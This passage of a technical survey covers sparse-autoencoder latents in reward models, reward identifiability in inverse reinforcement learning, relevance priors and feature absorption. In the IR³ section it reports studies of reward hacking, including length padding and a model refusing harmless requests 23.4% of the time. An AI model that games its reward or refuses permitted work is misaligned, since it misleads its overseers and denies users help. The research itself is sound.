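Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on the difference between the text embeddings of the two answers in each pair. It has only 32 latents, of which about four are active per pair, and a latent's sign shows which answer has more of the feature. A language model describes each latent, and a logistic regression estimates its effect on people's choices. Across seven datasets, the average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model and 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which answer A won than to one in which answer B won.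 The latents therefore achieve about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

The latents' descriptions are less reliable than their predictions. Another language model judged which answer fitted each description better, and its judgements had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the latents' activations. About 12 of the 32 latents per dataset had no description that passed a significance test, and the method drops those latents.

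In LMArena, a dataset of votes by chatbot users, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 points. Many of these refusals were appropriate, so Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal latent was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), without a detectable loss elsewhere. This is evidence that training on the original labels made the reward model unsafe, but it doesn't show what caused people's votes.

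A feature's effect can also depend on the prompts. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, apparently because it was irrelevant to what users had asked. A reward model with one fixed weight for this feature would also penalise it in answers to questions about climate policy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about detail, which a reward model can learn to favour on every prompt because better answers often have more of it.

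Movva and colleagues used a prior much like ARD's to study disagreement between annotators. For each feature, they gave every annotator a separate weight, drawn from a Gaussian whose variance they estimated from the data. The Gaussian is centred on the average annotator's weight, so a variance of zero means that everyone agrees, not that the feature is irrelevant. Annotators' weights varied most for the use of paragraphs instead of bullet points, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Most annotators preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

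*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds the latents into the reward model itself. The model, SARM, cuts Llama 3 off at its middle layer, passes the last token's activation through an SAE, and computes the reward as Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the activation of latent i. Each score is therefore an exact sum of the latents' contributions. In the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the SAE has 65,536 latents and keeps the 192 largest activations. One latent for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for harmful advice has −0.00088.

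This structure did not reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model based on a Llama model of the same size. Replacing the trained SAE with a randomly initialised layer lowered SARM's score to 68.4. Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety-related latent, which raised the scores of safe answers to safety prompts and left other scores nearly unchanged. This result was partly guaranteed, because a latent's weight affects only the answers in which it is active, and the chosen latent is active mostly in safe answers.

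SARM learns its weights from 80,000 comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss, which has no term that favours zero weights. ARD could help by refitting the weights on frozen latents with the Laplace approximation, although the covariance matrix M would have 4.3 billion entries and take up 34 gigabytes. *SparseRM* (2025) selects latents with less computation, keeping those that differ most between preferred and rejected answers. But it scores each latent separately, so it can keep several that carry the same information.

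Existing reward models may not need a regression, because their last step is usually linear. If an SAE rewrites the final activation as a sum of directions dᵢ, the weight of each latent is the dot product of dᵢ and the reward head's weight vector. The library *reward-lens* (2026) computes these weights directly. They don't need to be estimated with a relevance prior, though the SAE's reconstruction error leaves part of the reward unexplained. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses latents that respond to formatting, without retraining the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) feeds latents to a classifier that detects unstable preferences.

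| Work | What makes the latents sparse | How latents get their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | BatchTopK: keeps the largest activations across a batch of pairs | Logistic regression on people's choices |
| Zhang and colleagues (SARM) | TopK: keeps the largest activations in each answer | Bradley-Terry training |
| *reward-lens* | TopK | Calculated from the reward head |
| *SteerRM* | L1 penalty on activations | Keeps the existing reward model |
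| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Gated SAE with an L1 penalty | Trains a separate classifier |

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects that SAEs learn latents without regard to reward, so the latents may not be the properties people care about. It also objects that the latents' weights are usually the same for every prompt. It instead proposes a mixture of experts, which learns several small reward functions from the preference data and combines them according to the prompt. The objection to fixed weights also applies to ARD and DRD.

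### Which reward explains the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's actions and looks for a reward that would make them sensible. The environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a discount factor γ that reduces the value of later rewards. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), turned the problem into one of finding a probability distribution over reward functions:

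p(R | actions) ∝ p(R) ∏ exp(αQ_R(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ_R(s, a′)).

Here Q_R(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The sum runs over all actions a′ available in that state, and α sets how reliably the agent picks the best one.

Attributing reward is difficult because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, and that multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a less obvious ambiguity in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. If each state s is assigned any number Φ(s), called its potential, then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. They also proved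 that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the reward preserves the optimal behaviour in every environment.

Consider a robot that delivers a parcel by a bridge or a tunnel, with γ = 1. The shaped and sparse rewards in this table both come from adding potentials to the original one:

| Step | Original | Shaped | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bridge to customer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
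| Depot to tunnel | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Tunnel to customer | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Total by bridge | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total by tunnel | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The potentials cancel along a route except for the difference between the customer's and the depot's, which is the same for both routes. The bridge's total reward is therefore always higher by 1, even though the shaped reward is largest for entering the tunnel. With α = 1, the robot takes the bridge 73% of the time under all three rewards, so even a million observed trips would not change the rewards' relative probabilities from the prior.

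Researchers began using sparse priors to choose among such rewards early on. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how Ng and Russell added an L1 penalty, as in the lasso, to make the reward non-zero in only a few states. In the robot example, four such rewards have only one non-zero entry: +1 on either bridge step or −1 on either tunnel step. A prior that counts non-zero entries does not distinguish between these four, and it rules out the original reward, which has two. ARD narrows the choice even less, because its evidence depends only on the sum of the four variances.

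DRD's prior would also depend on which steps are neighbours. If the two steps of each route are neighbours, it favours rewards spread over both steps of one route, such as 0.5 for entering the bridge and 0.5 for leaving it. This pattern would come entirely from the kernel, so it would not show that the robot values the whole crossing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) observes that researchers commonly add assumptions until only one reward remains. Sparse and region-coupled priors do this by selecting one of the equivalent rewards, but the selection is not evidence that this reward is the true one.

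*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any reward with the right optimal behaviour is good enough for computing that behaviour. But the choice can matter for predicting behaviour in a changed environment. Suppose someone builds a road from the bridge back to the depot, and travelling on it earns nothing. A robot with the sparse reward would enter the bridge again and again to collect 1 each time, while one with the original reward would still deliver the parcel. Watching the robot in the new environment would therefore distinguish the two rewards, which no prior could do.

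### Recovering a language model's reward

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine the two questions. They start with two versions of a language model, one from before and one from after training on a reward model that they treat as unknown. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and train a new reward network to pick out the trained model's answer. A TopK SAE then splits the recovered reward into latents. The SAE's training gives extra weight to errors that would change the reward, which partly answers the objection that SAEs ignore reward.

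In theory, the reward is less ambiguous in this setting than in the robot's. If training reaches its optimum, an answer's reward equals β log(π_E/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where π₀ and π_E are the answer's probabilities before and after training and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. In practice, training may stop short of the optimum, and sampled answers provide little information about rare ones. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same model, and aim only to find one that explains the change in behaviour.

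In tests of the method with five known reward models, the rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Language models trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean that a judge could not tell them apart.

In reward hacking, a model earns high scores without giving better answers. To find the latents behind it, the researchers looked for those whose contribution was unusually high on known examples. For a bias towards long answers, they found 22 latents in four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In a model that refused too often, they found 19 latents for refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Retraining with a penalty on these latents cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good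 evidence that the latents matter as a group, but the method needs 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking, so it may miss kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

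## Where the independence assumptions fail

The latents that Beigi and colleagues linked to long answers fell into only four groups. Latents in the same group may carry much the same information. If they do, the data contain little evidence about which of them accounts for the long answers. ARD and DRD make different independence assumptions, so they treat such overlaps differently.

### Three kinds of independence

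| Assumption | ARD | DRD | Smooth-DRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior variances are independent of each other | Yes | No | No |
| Given the variances, the weights are independent before the data are seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| The features are uncorrelated | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The assumptions about variances and weights are part of the prior, so a researcher can change them by choosing another method. No prior can remove correlation between features, because it is a property of the columns of X.

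The formulas for the posterior and the evidence hold for any X, but correlation between latents makes it harder to select the right one. Suppose only one of two latents matters, and its true effect is five standard errors when it is fitted alone. If the latents have a correlation of 0.5, the irrelevant one gives the better fit to the output less than 1% of the time. This rises to 21% at a correlation of 0.95 and 36% at 0.99.

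Wu and colleagues could compare DRD's selections with the truth only in simulations with independent columns, so the results don't show how well it selects among correlated features.

### Two identical latents

Suppose two latents have the same column x. Their contribution to the covariance of y is (v₁ + v₂)xxᵀ, so the evidence depends only on the sum of their variances. If the best sum is 1, the variances (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the same evidence. The posterior means μⱼ = vⱼxᵀC⁻¹y divide the total weight in the same ratio as the variances, so the data determine the total credit but not how to divide it between the latents.

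In ARD, the division of variance between the two latents depends on the algorithm. MacKay's update multiplies both variances by the same factor at every step, so it preserves their starting ratio and gives an even split if they start equal. When started from an empty model, Faul and Tipping's method gives all the variance to whichever latent it updates first.

DRD has a prior on u, the logarithm of the variance, and this prior can choose between the divisions. Let a₁ and a₂ be the distances of u₁ and u₂ above the mean b, and let r be the correlation between u₁ and u₂. The penalty is

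(a₁² − 2ra₁a₂ + a₂²) / (2ρ(1 − r²)).

With Wu and colleagues' settings of b = −8 and ρ = 36, keeping one latent gives u = 0 for that latent and u = −8 for the other. An even split gives u = log 0.5 = −0.69 for both.

| | a₁ and a₂ | Penalty if r = 0 | Penalty if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one latent | 8 and 0 | 0.89 | 4.68 |
| Split evenly | 7.31 and 7.31 | 1.48 | 0.78 |

If u₁ and u₂ are independent, the prior density is 1.8 times higher for keeping one latent than for an even split, because an even split requires two large departures from −8. At a correlation of 0.9, a large difference between the two is much less plausible, so the density is 49 times higher for the even split, without any new data. The most probable split changes gradually as the correlation rises. It is about 98:2 at a correlation of 0.5, about 85:15 at 0.7, and 50:50 at correlations above 0.76.

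The division also affects the error bars. Suppose the data determine the sum of the two weights almost exactly. If DRD keeps one latent, both error bars are close to zero. After an even split, the difference between the weights still has its prior variance of 1, so each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5. The weights are independent under the prior, but their posterior correlation is close to −1 because a larger value for one requires a smaller value for the other. These wide error bars describe more accurately what the data show. If smooth-DRD gives the weights a prior correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.11, and this extra precision comes entirely from the prior.

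The more useful answer depends on the purpose. A monitor that predicts a behaviour needs only one of the latents, since the other adds no information, but someone trying to remove the behaviour needs to know about both, because the network may use either. For an audit, the even split is usually safer, but a cutoff on individual weights can then remove every latent in the group. If ten identical latents share a total weight of 1, each gets 0.1, and a cutoff of 0.2 removes them all. Applying the cutoff to the group's total weight avoids this.

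Ablating identical latents independently can separate them, because their columns in the design matrix then differ. However, backup components that take over after an ablation may hide an effect.

### Splitting and absorption

SAEs often divide one property among several latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that detect a word's first letter in the language model Gemma-2-2B. In an example of feature splitting, one SAE had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". The two latents fire on different tokens, so they aren't duplicates, but each has fewer examples than a single latent for both cases would. If the examples behind an effect of two standard errors are split equally between two latents, the effect for each is only about 1.4 standard errors, and ARD is more likely to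 miss it. DRD could recover some of the loss by pooling the two latents.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with "S", but it did not fire on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. Removing the "starts with S" part from the latent before ablating it eliminated most of this effect.

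Absorption has been reproduced in a toy SAE with four latents and four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. One feature, the child, was then made to fire only when another, the parent, was also active. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent learned the sum of both directions.

The blog post *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* shows why training favours absorption. Let δ be the share of the parent's direction that the child's latent absorbs. When both features are present, the parent's latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the child's with strength 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ, so an L1 penalty on activations pushes δ towards 1. In the proof, the child's decoder direction grows longer as it absorbs more. If every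 decoder direction must have length 1, full absorption reduces the total activation from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1, which still lowers the penalty.

*Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* found that absorption can happen even when the features only sometimes occur together, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. If the features' relative strengths vary, the parent's latent sometimes fires weakly instead of switching off.

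Absorption creates exceptions that an attribution can miss. Suppose a behaviour depends on whether a word starts with "S", and the effect is 0.3 times the standard deviation of the noise. Of 1,000 prompts, 250 contain such a word, and in 50 of these a more specific latent has absorbed the feature. The general latent's true weight is then about 3.8 standard errors and the specific latent's about 2. If the specific latent fires on only five prompts, its true weight is 0.7 standard errors, and ARD prunes it 58% of the time. The list of retained latents would then look complete but omit the effect on those five prompts.

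Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. They suggest using the group lasso or hierarchical sparse coding during SAE training to remedy it. In attribution, a kernel could couple the general latent to the specific ones, but a kernel based on the similarity of their directions might miss the relationship. For example, the "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that best predicts whether a word starts with "S".

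Correlated features cause a different problem when an SAE has too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that the SAE merges parts of these features into one latent. The reconstruction loss causes the merging, so changing the sparsity penalty does not prevent it. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found similar mixing in a toy SAE that activated an average of 1.8 latents, below the 2.0 needed for the data. Four latents included some of a fifth feature, with the same sign as the correlation. There was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated. Correlation can therefore distort the columns of X before the regression begins.

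### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can divide the activations differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match in the other SAE. By this standard, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Many of these latents were easy to interpret, so a clear description does not show that a latent will reappear in another SAE.

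Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked whether each latent in one SAE had a match in the other 95. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. The results depended on the type of SAE:

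| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

More training helped only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable.

Unstable latents may not matter much for many behaviours. They often detected fragments of words, and they fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this difference by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, removing the unstable ones harmed the model's predictions much less.

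The unstable latents also lie in similar subspaces across runs. A toy model with 80 features in general directions and 20 in one plane shows how this can happen. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Any two independent directions in a plane span it, so different runs can find the same plane and describe it with different latents.

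This supports giving credit to groups of latents, much like reporting the total weight of two duplicates. But for GPT-2, the shared subspace had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the full activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Saying that a behaviour depends on such a large subspace would explain little, so a useful group would have to be much smaller. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their toy model does not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

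One response is to train SAEs that agree more often. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the instability to training the encoder and decoder separately, and reports that aligning them makes dictionaries more similar across runs. It also reports that an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, appeared stable because every run started from the same point. Another response is to pool latents from several runs, but stable features then appear many times, and these near-duplicates are the hardest latents for the regression to separate. When Gerasimov and colleagues pooled dictionaries to build a more stable SAE, they first removed latents with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool.

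### Latents near the cutoff

TopK SAEs introduce a further dependence between latents. The encoder scores each latent, and the SAE keeps only the k highest positive scores, so whether a latent is active depends on the scores of all the others. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how this affects attribution graphs, which use derivatives to predict how changing a latent in one layer will change the latents in the next.

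Li studied five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two consecutive layers of a small Pythia model. At 512 token positions, Li set each active latent in the earlier layer to zero in turn and recomputed the later layer. In 74% to 89% of cases, this changed which latents the later SAE selected. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

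A standard attribution graph misses these changes because it keeps the original selection. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every score and selects the top k again. On the main pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose features don't compete for places, the standard graph had an error of only 0.075.

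But the margin graph, though more accurate, was worse than the standard graph at predicting the model's own behaviour. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 with the margin graph, 0.146 with the standard graph, and 0.237 when predicting no change. When one latent replaced another, the SAE's output changed by more than the model's actual activations did, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Some of the switching therefore reflects how the SAE represents the activations and has little effect on what the network does.

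The cutoff also explains some of the disagreement between training runs. Li rewrote each latent in one SAE as a sparse combination of latents in another, then used these combinations to translate attribution graphs between the two. The translation recovered 85% of the graph's squared size with all the second SAE's latents, but 47% with only its selected latents. Adding back the tenth of unselected latents closest to the cutoff closed 73% of this gap, while adding back a random tenth closed 11%.

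A regression on TopK activations has the same weakness. Two similar latents with nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, so one appears fully active and the other absent. Using the scores of latents near the cutoff as columns might avoid this, but it would add correlated columns and so make coupling or grouping more important.

### Independence between tokens

So far the overlaps have been between latents. Language also creates strong dependence between positions in a text, because words about the same event or person share much of their context. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, proved that standard SAEs assume no such dependence. An SAE minimises

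Σₜ [‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)],

where xₜ is the activation at token t, zₜ holds the latents, D is the dictionary and R is the sparsity penalty. As with ridge regression and the lasso, one can read the penalty as a negative log-prior:

p(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ ∏ₜ exp(−λR(zₜ)).

The sum over tokens has become a product, so the latents at different positions are independent. Each factor also has the same form, so the expected number of active latents under the prior is the same at the start of a text as at the end. Limits on the number of active latents, as in TopK, also apply to each token separately and imply the same assumptions.

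The paper then tested these assumptions on two language models. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial comparison signal whose statistics did not change over time. Correlations between activations also varied with position. Up to 80% of the variance of an activation lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations, whereas 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space (the size used by Gemma-2-2B) would capture about 22%.

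Even when an independent prior is false, the latents can still be correlated after training, just as the weights of two identical features became correlated once the data were taken into account. The prior matters most when the SAE has too few active latents. Lubana and colleagues proved that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE must switch between sets of latents even for nearby activations. They suggest this could help explain feature splitting.

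Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

1. An attention layer combines information from earlier tokens into a predictable code, z_p.
2. The method subtracts Dz_p from the current activation.
3. A TopK or BatchTopK step turns the remainder into a sparse novel code, z_n.
4. Training minimises ‖xₜ − D(z_p + z_n)‖² plus a sparsity penalty on z_n alone.

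The method reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations about as well as the best standard SAEs. On stories, for example, it explained 73% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. To see what the codes represented, they separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and measured how similar each code was to them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Standard SAEs | Predictable code | Novel code |
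|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly changing part | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Quickly changing part | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The predictable code was also more similar for tokens from the same event in a story than for tokens from different events. This pattern was much weaker in standard SAEs. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable code linked the words according to the correct reading, while the standard SAE codes reflected the misleading one. These results show that the standard codes miss structure in the activations, but they are weaker evidence about attribution, because similarity between codes does not show which part affects the model's output.

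One could also handle time as DRD does, by giving each latent a separate weight at each position and coupling the prior variances of nearby positions, so that a latent relevant at one token is likely to be relevant at the next. This solves a different problem from Temporal Feature Analysis, because it changes the prior on the weights rather than the columns of X.

Suppose a feature's activation at the second token is x₂ = 0.9x₁ + n₂, where n₂ is new information and x₁ and x₂ both have variance 1. The columns x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, which DRD leaves unchanged. Temporal Feature Analysis would ideally split x₂ into 0.9x₁ and n₂. A regression can estimate the weight of n₂ reliably because n₂ is uncorrelated with x₁. But the column 0.9x₁ is an exact multiple of the first token's column, so, as with identical latents, the regression cannot determine from the data how to divide credit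 between the two positions. Coupling would favour sharing it.

The methods could therefore be combined, with coupled variances for the predictable code and independent variances for the novel one. This is only a proposal, and it would need a more flexible prior than standard DRD. DRD's mean b is constant and its kernel depends only on the distance between positions, whereas Lubana and colleagues found that activations become more complex as a text goes on. A smooth u would also blur the boundary between two events. The novel code's prior still assumes independence over time, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

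### An explicit prior inside the autoencoder

Variational SAEs make the prior on the latents explicit. The encoder gives each latent a mean μ and a variance σ², samples a value from that Gaussian, and keeps the k largest values. A penalty keeps the Gaussians close to a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise was meant to limit how much information each latent could carry and so encourage more general features. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a one-layer language model with 2,048 latents, 256 of them active at a time, and did 13 training runs for most configurations.

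Public versions of the method fix σ² at 1 and do not sample. The penalty then reduces to ½‖μ‖², as in ridge regression. After Baker and Li matched five implementation details, they found no difference between this version and a TopK SAE with that penalty. Both explained about 85% of the variance, compared with 90% for a TopK SAE without the penalty.

With sampling on and σ learned, explained variance fell to 33% even with the weakest penalty tested. Removing the penalty raised it to only 35%, so sampling caused nearly all of the loss. In an ordinary TopK SAE, the last latent selected typically exceeded the first one rejected by only 0.0001, while the sampling noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.05. In one trained model, two passes over the same token selected sets of latents that shared 11% of their combined members, compared with 7% by chance.

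Even without noise, a Gaussian prior with one fixed variance can favour near-identical latents that a later regression cannot separate. If one latent represents a component of size c, the ridge penalty is proportional to c². If two latents with the same direction each represent half of it, the penalty is proportional to 2(c/2)² = c²/2. An L1 penalty is the same in both cases.

Every latent had the same prior variance and the model never learned which variances to shrink, so this failure does not count against ARD. Baker and Li suggest trying a prior that puts some probability on exactly zero, such as the spike-and-slab prior. If each latent had a 10% chance of being active, activating a second copy would lower the prior odds by a factor of nine, which would discourage duplicates.

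## Where linearity fails, and relevance priors for nonlinear models

Duplicate latents make credit hard to divide, but a linear model can still describe their joint effect. When components are redundant, so that one can replace another, the effect of ablating one depends on whether the other is intact. A linear model has no interaction term to represent this dependence.

### When either of two heads is enough

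Return to the case where either of two components, here attention heads A and B, is enough to make the output 1. Let a and b be 1 when the heads are on and 0 when they are off. Then

y = a + b − ab.

The product ab is the interaction. Ablating A or B alone leaves the output at 1, so ablating one head at a time gives both a score of zero.

Random masks do better because some of them switch off both heads. Let α be the ablation rate. When A is on, the output is always 1. When A is off, the output is 1 only if B is on, which has probability 1 − α. Switching A on therefore raises the average output by α, and with enough runs least squares gives each head this weight. The fit explains a fraction R² = 2α/(1 + α) of the output's variance.

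| Ablation rate | Weight of each head | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

As in the refusal example, the relevance of A and B depends on the ablation rate. The weight approaches 0 at very low rates, matching the effect of removing one head from an intact network, and 1 at very high rates, matching the effect of restoring one head when both are off.

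Low rates also make the redundancy easy to miss. At a rate of 10%, both heads are switched off in only one run in 100 on average, so there is a 37% chance that this never happens in 100 runs. At 5%, the chance is 78%. If it never happens, the output never changes, and no prior can recover the effect. With three heads, any one of which is enough, the weight of each falls to α², which is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and 0.01 at 10%.

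Now suppose the network needs both heads, so y = ab. Each weight is then 1 − α. At an ablation rate of 50%, the weights are again 0.5 and R² is again 0.67, so the weights alone cannot distinguish this case from redundancy. Repeating the experiment at another rate would distinguish them, because the weights increase with the ablation rate when the heads are redundant and decrease when both are needed.

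### Self-repair in language models

Self-repair means that other components partly compensate for an ablated one. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name, and earlier work identified eight others as their backups.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the logits of the two names. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not compensate, lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

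Gong and colleagues also proved that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component. To find backups, they measure each head's ablation effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A random backup ranked above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure was 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depended on removing the name movers in particular.

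ARD could use the same idea in two rounds. After the first fit, one would ablate in every run all the components that fit had listed, then fit the remaining components again. If the first round had listed only A, B would get a weight of 1 in the second round at any ablation rate.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied the same circuit by replacing a head's activations with those from a prompt containing different names. Replacing one name mover's activations in an otherwise normal run lowered the margin by 0.29. Restoring the same head's normal activations in a run on the altered prompt raised the margin by 2.58, almost nine times as much. The difference measures the interaction between the head and the rest of the network.

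Interactions can change the sign of an effect. Replacing the activations of the 118 heads outside the known circuit lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the activations of the circuit's heads were also altered. A linear model gives these heads one total weight, which can't be right in both cases.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the label "backup" covers heads that behave differently from one another. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when they were not. Gong and colleagues measured the backups as a group and used a different kind of ablation, which may explain why their evidence for compensation looks more uniform.

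Additive scores are also more trustworthy for small edits to the prompt than for large ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a bound on the interaction that is proportional to the change in the head's output, the change in the signals that bypass it, and the curvature of the later computation. When the two prompts differed by one word, such as a singular noun in place of a plural, removing heads and restoring them gave almost identical rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.996. With different names and no repeated name, the correlation was 0.51.

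### Compensation without a dormant backup

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablated one were already working against it, and did not switch on after the damage as the word "repair" suggests. They studied four language models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict, and measured the contribution of 81 later directions.

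The contributions of 68 of them changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these contributed more to the correct verdict as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at strengths between them, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91. A backup that stayed dormant until a threshold would produce a bend instead of a straight line. The evidence comes mainly from one task and from directions whose output weights relate clearly to truth or falsity, so dormant backups may still exist elsewhere.

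For regression on masks, the two accounts have similar consequences. Suppose that A contributes 1 to the output and a later component, R, subtracts 0.4 of whatever A contributes. With a mask r for R, the output is

y = a − 0.4ar.

Ablating A alone lowers the output by 0.6, although its direct contribution is 1. Least squares gives A a weight of 0.64 at an ablation rate of 10% and 0.80 at 50%. Both components respond linearly to their inputs, but their masks interact because one component takes the other's output as input. Removing all the nonlinear operations from a deep network would therefore not make the effects of its masks additive.

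Self-repair may weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested the name task in six Pythia models. They compared ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from the heads that retrieve the correct name. In the 410-million-parameter model, the other components more than made up for the loss, leaving the margin about 0.05 logits above its original value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost.

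Part of the explanation, similar to Ahmad and colleagues' account, is that some heads normally suppress the leading answer and suppress it less when it weakens. This suppression was about 25% of the normal margin in the smallest Pythia model but only about 5% in the largest, which left little suppression to remove. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in the OPT models. If the trend continued in much larger models, additive attribution would become more accurate for circuits of this kind, but one task in models of up to 12 billion parameters is limited evidence for that.

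### How far additive fits go

Despite these interactions, COAR's additive fits predicted the effects of new ablations well, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.85. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They sorted the connections in GPT-2 small's circuits into three kinds: AND gates, which need all their inputs; OR gates, which need only one; and additive gates, which sum them. The additive gates contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds.

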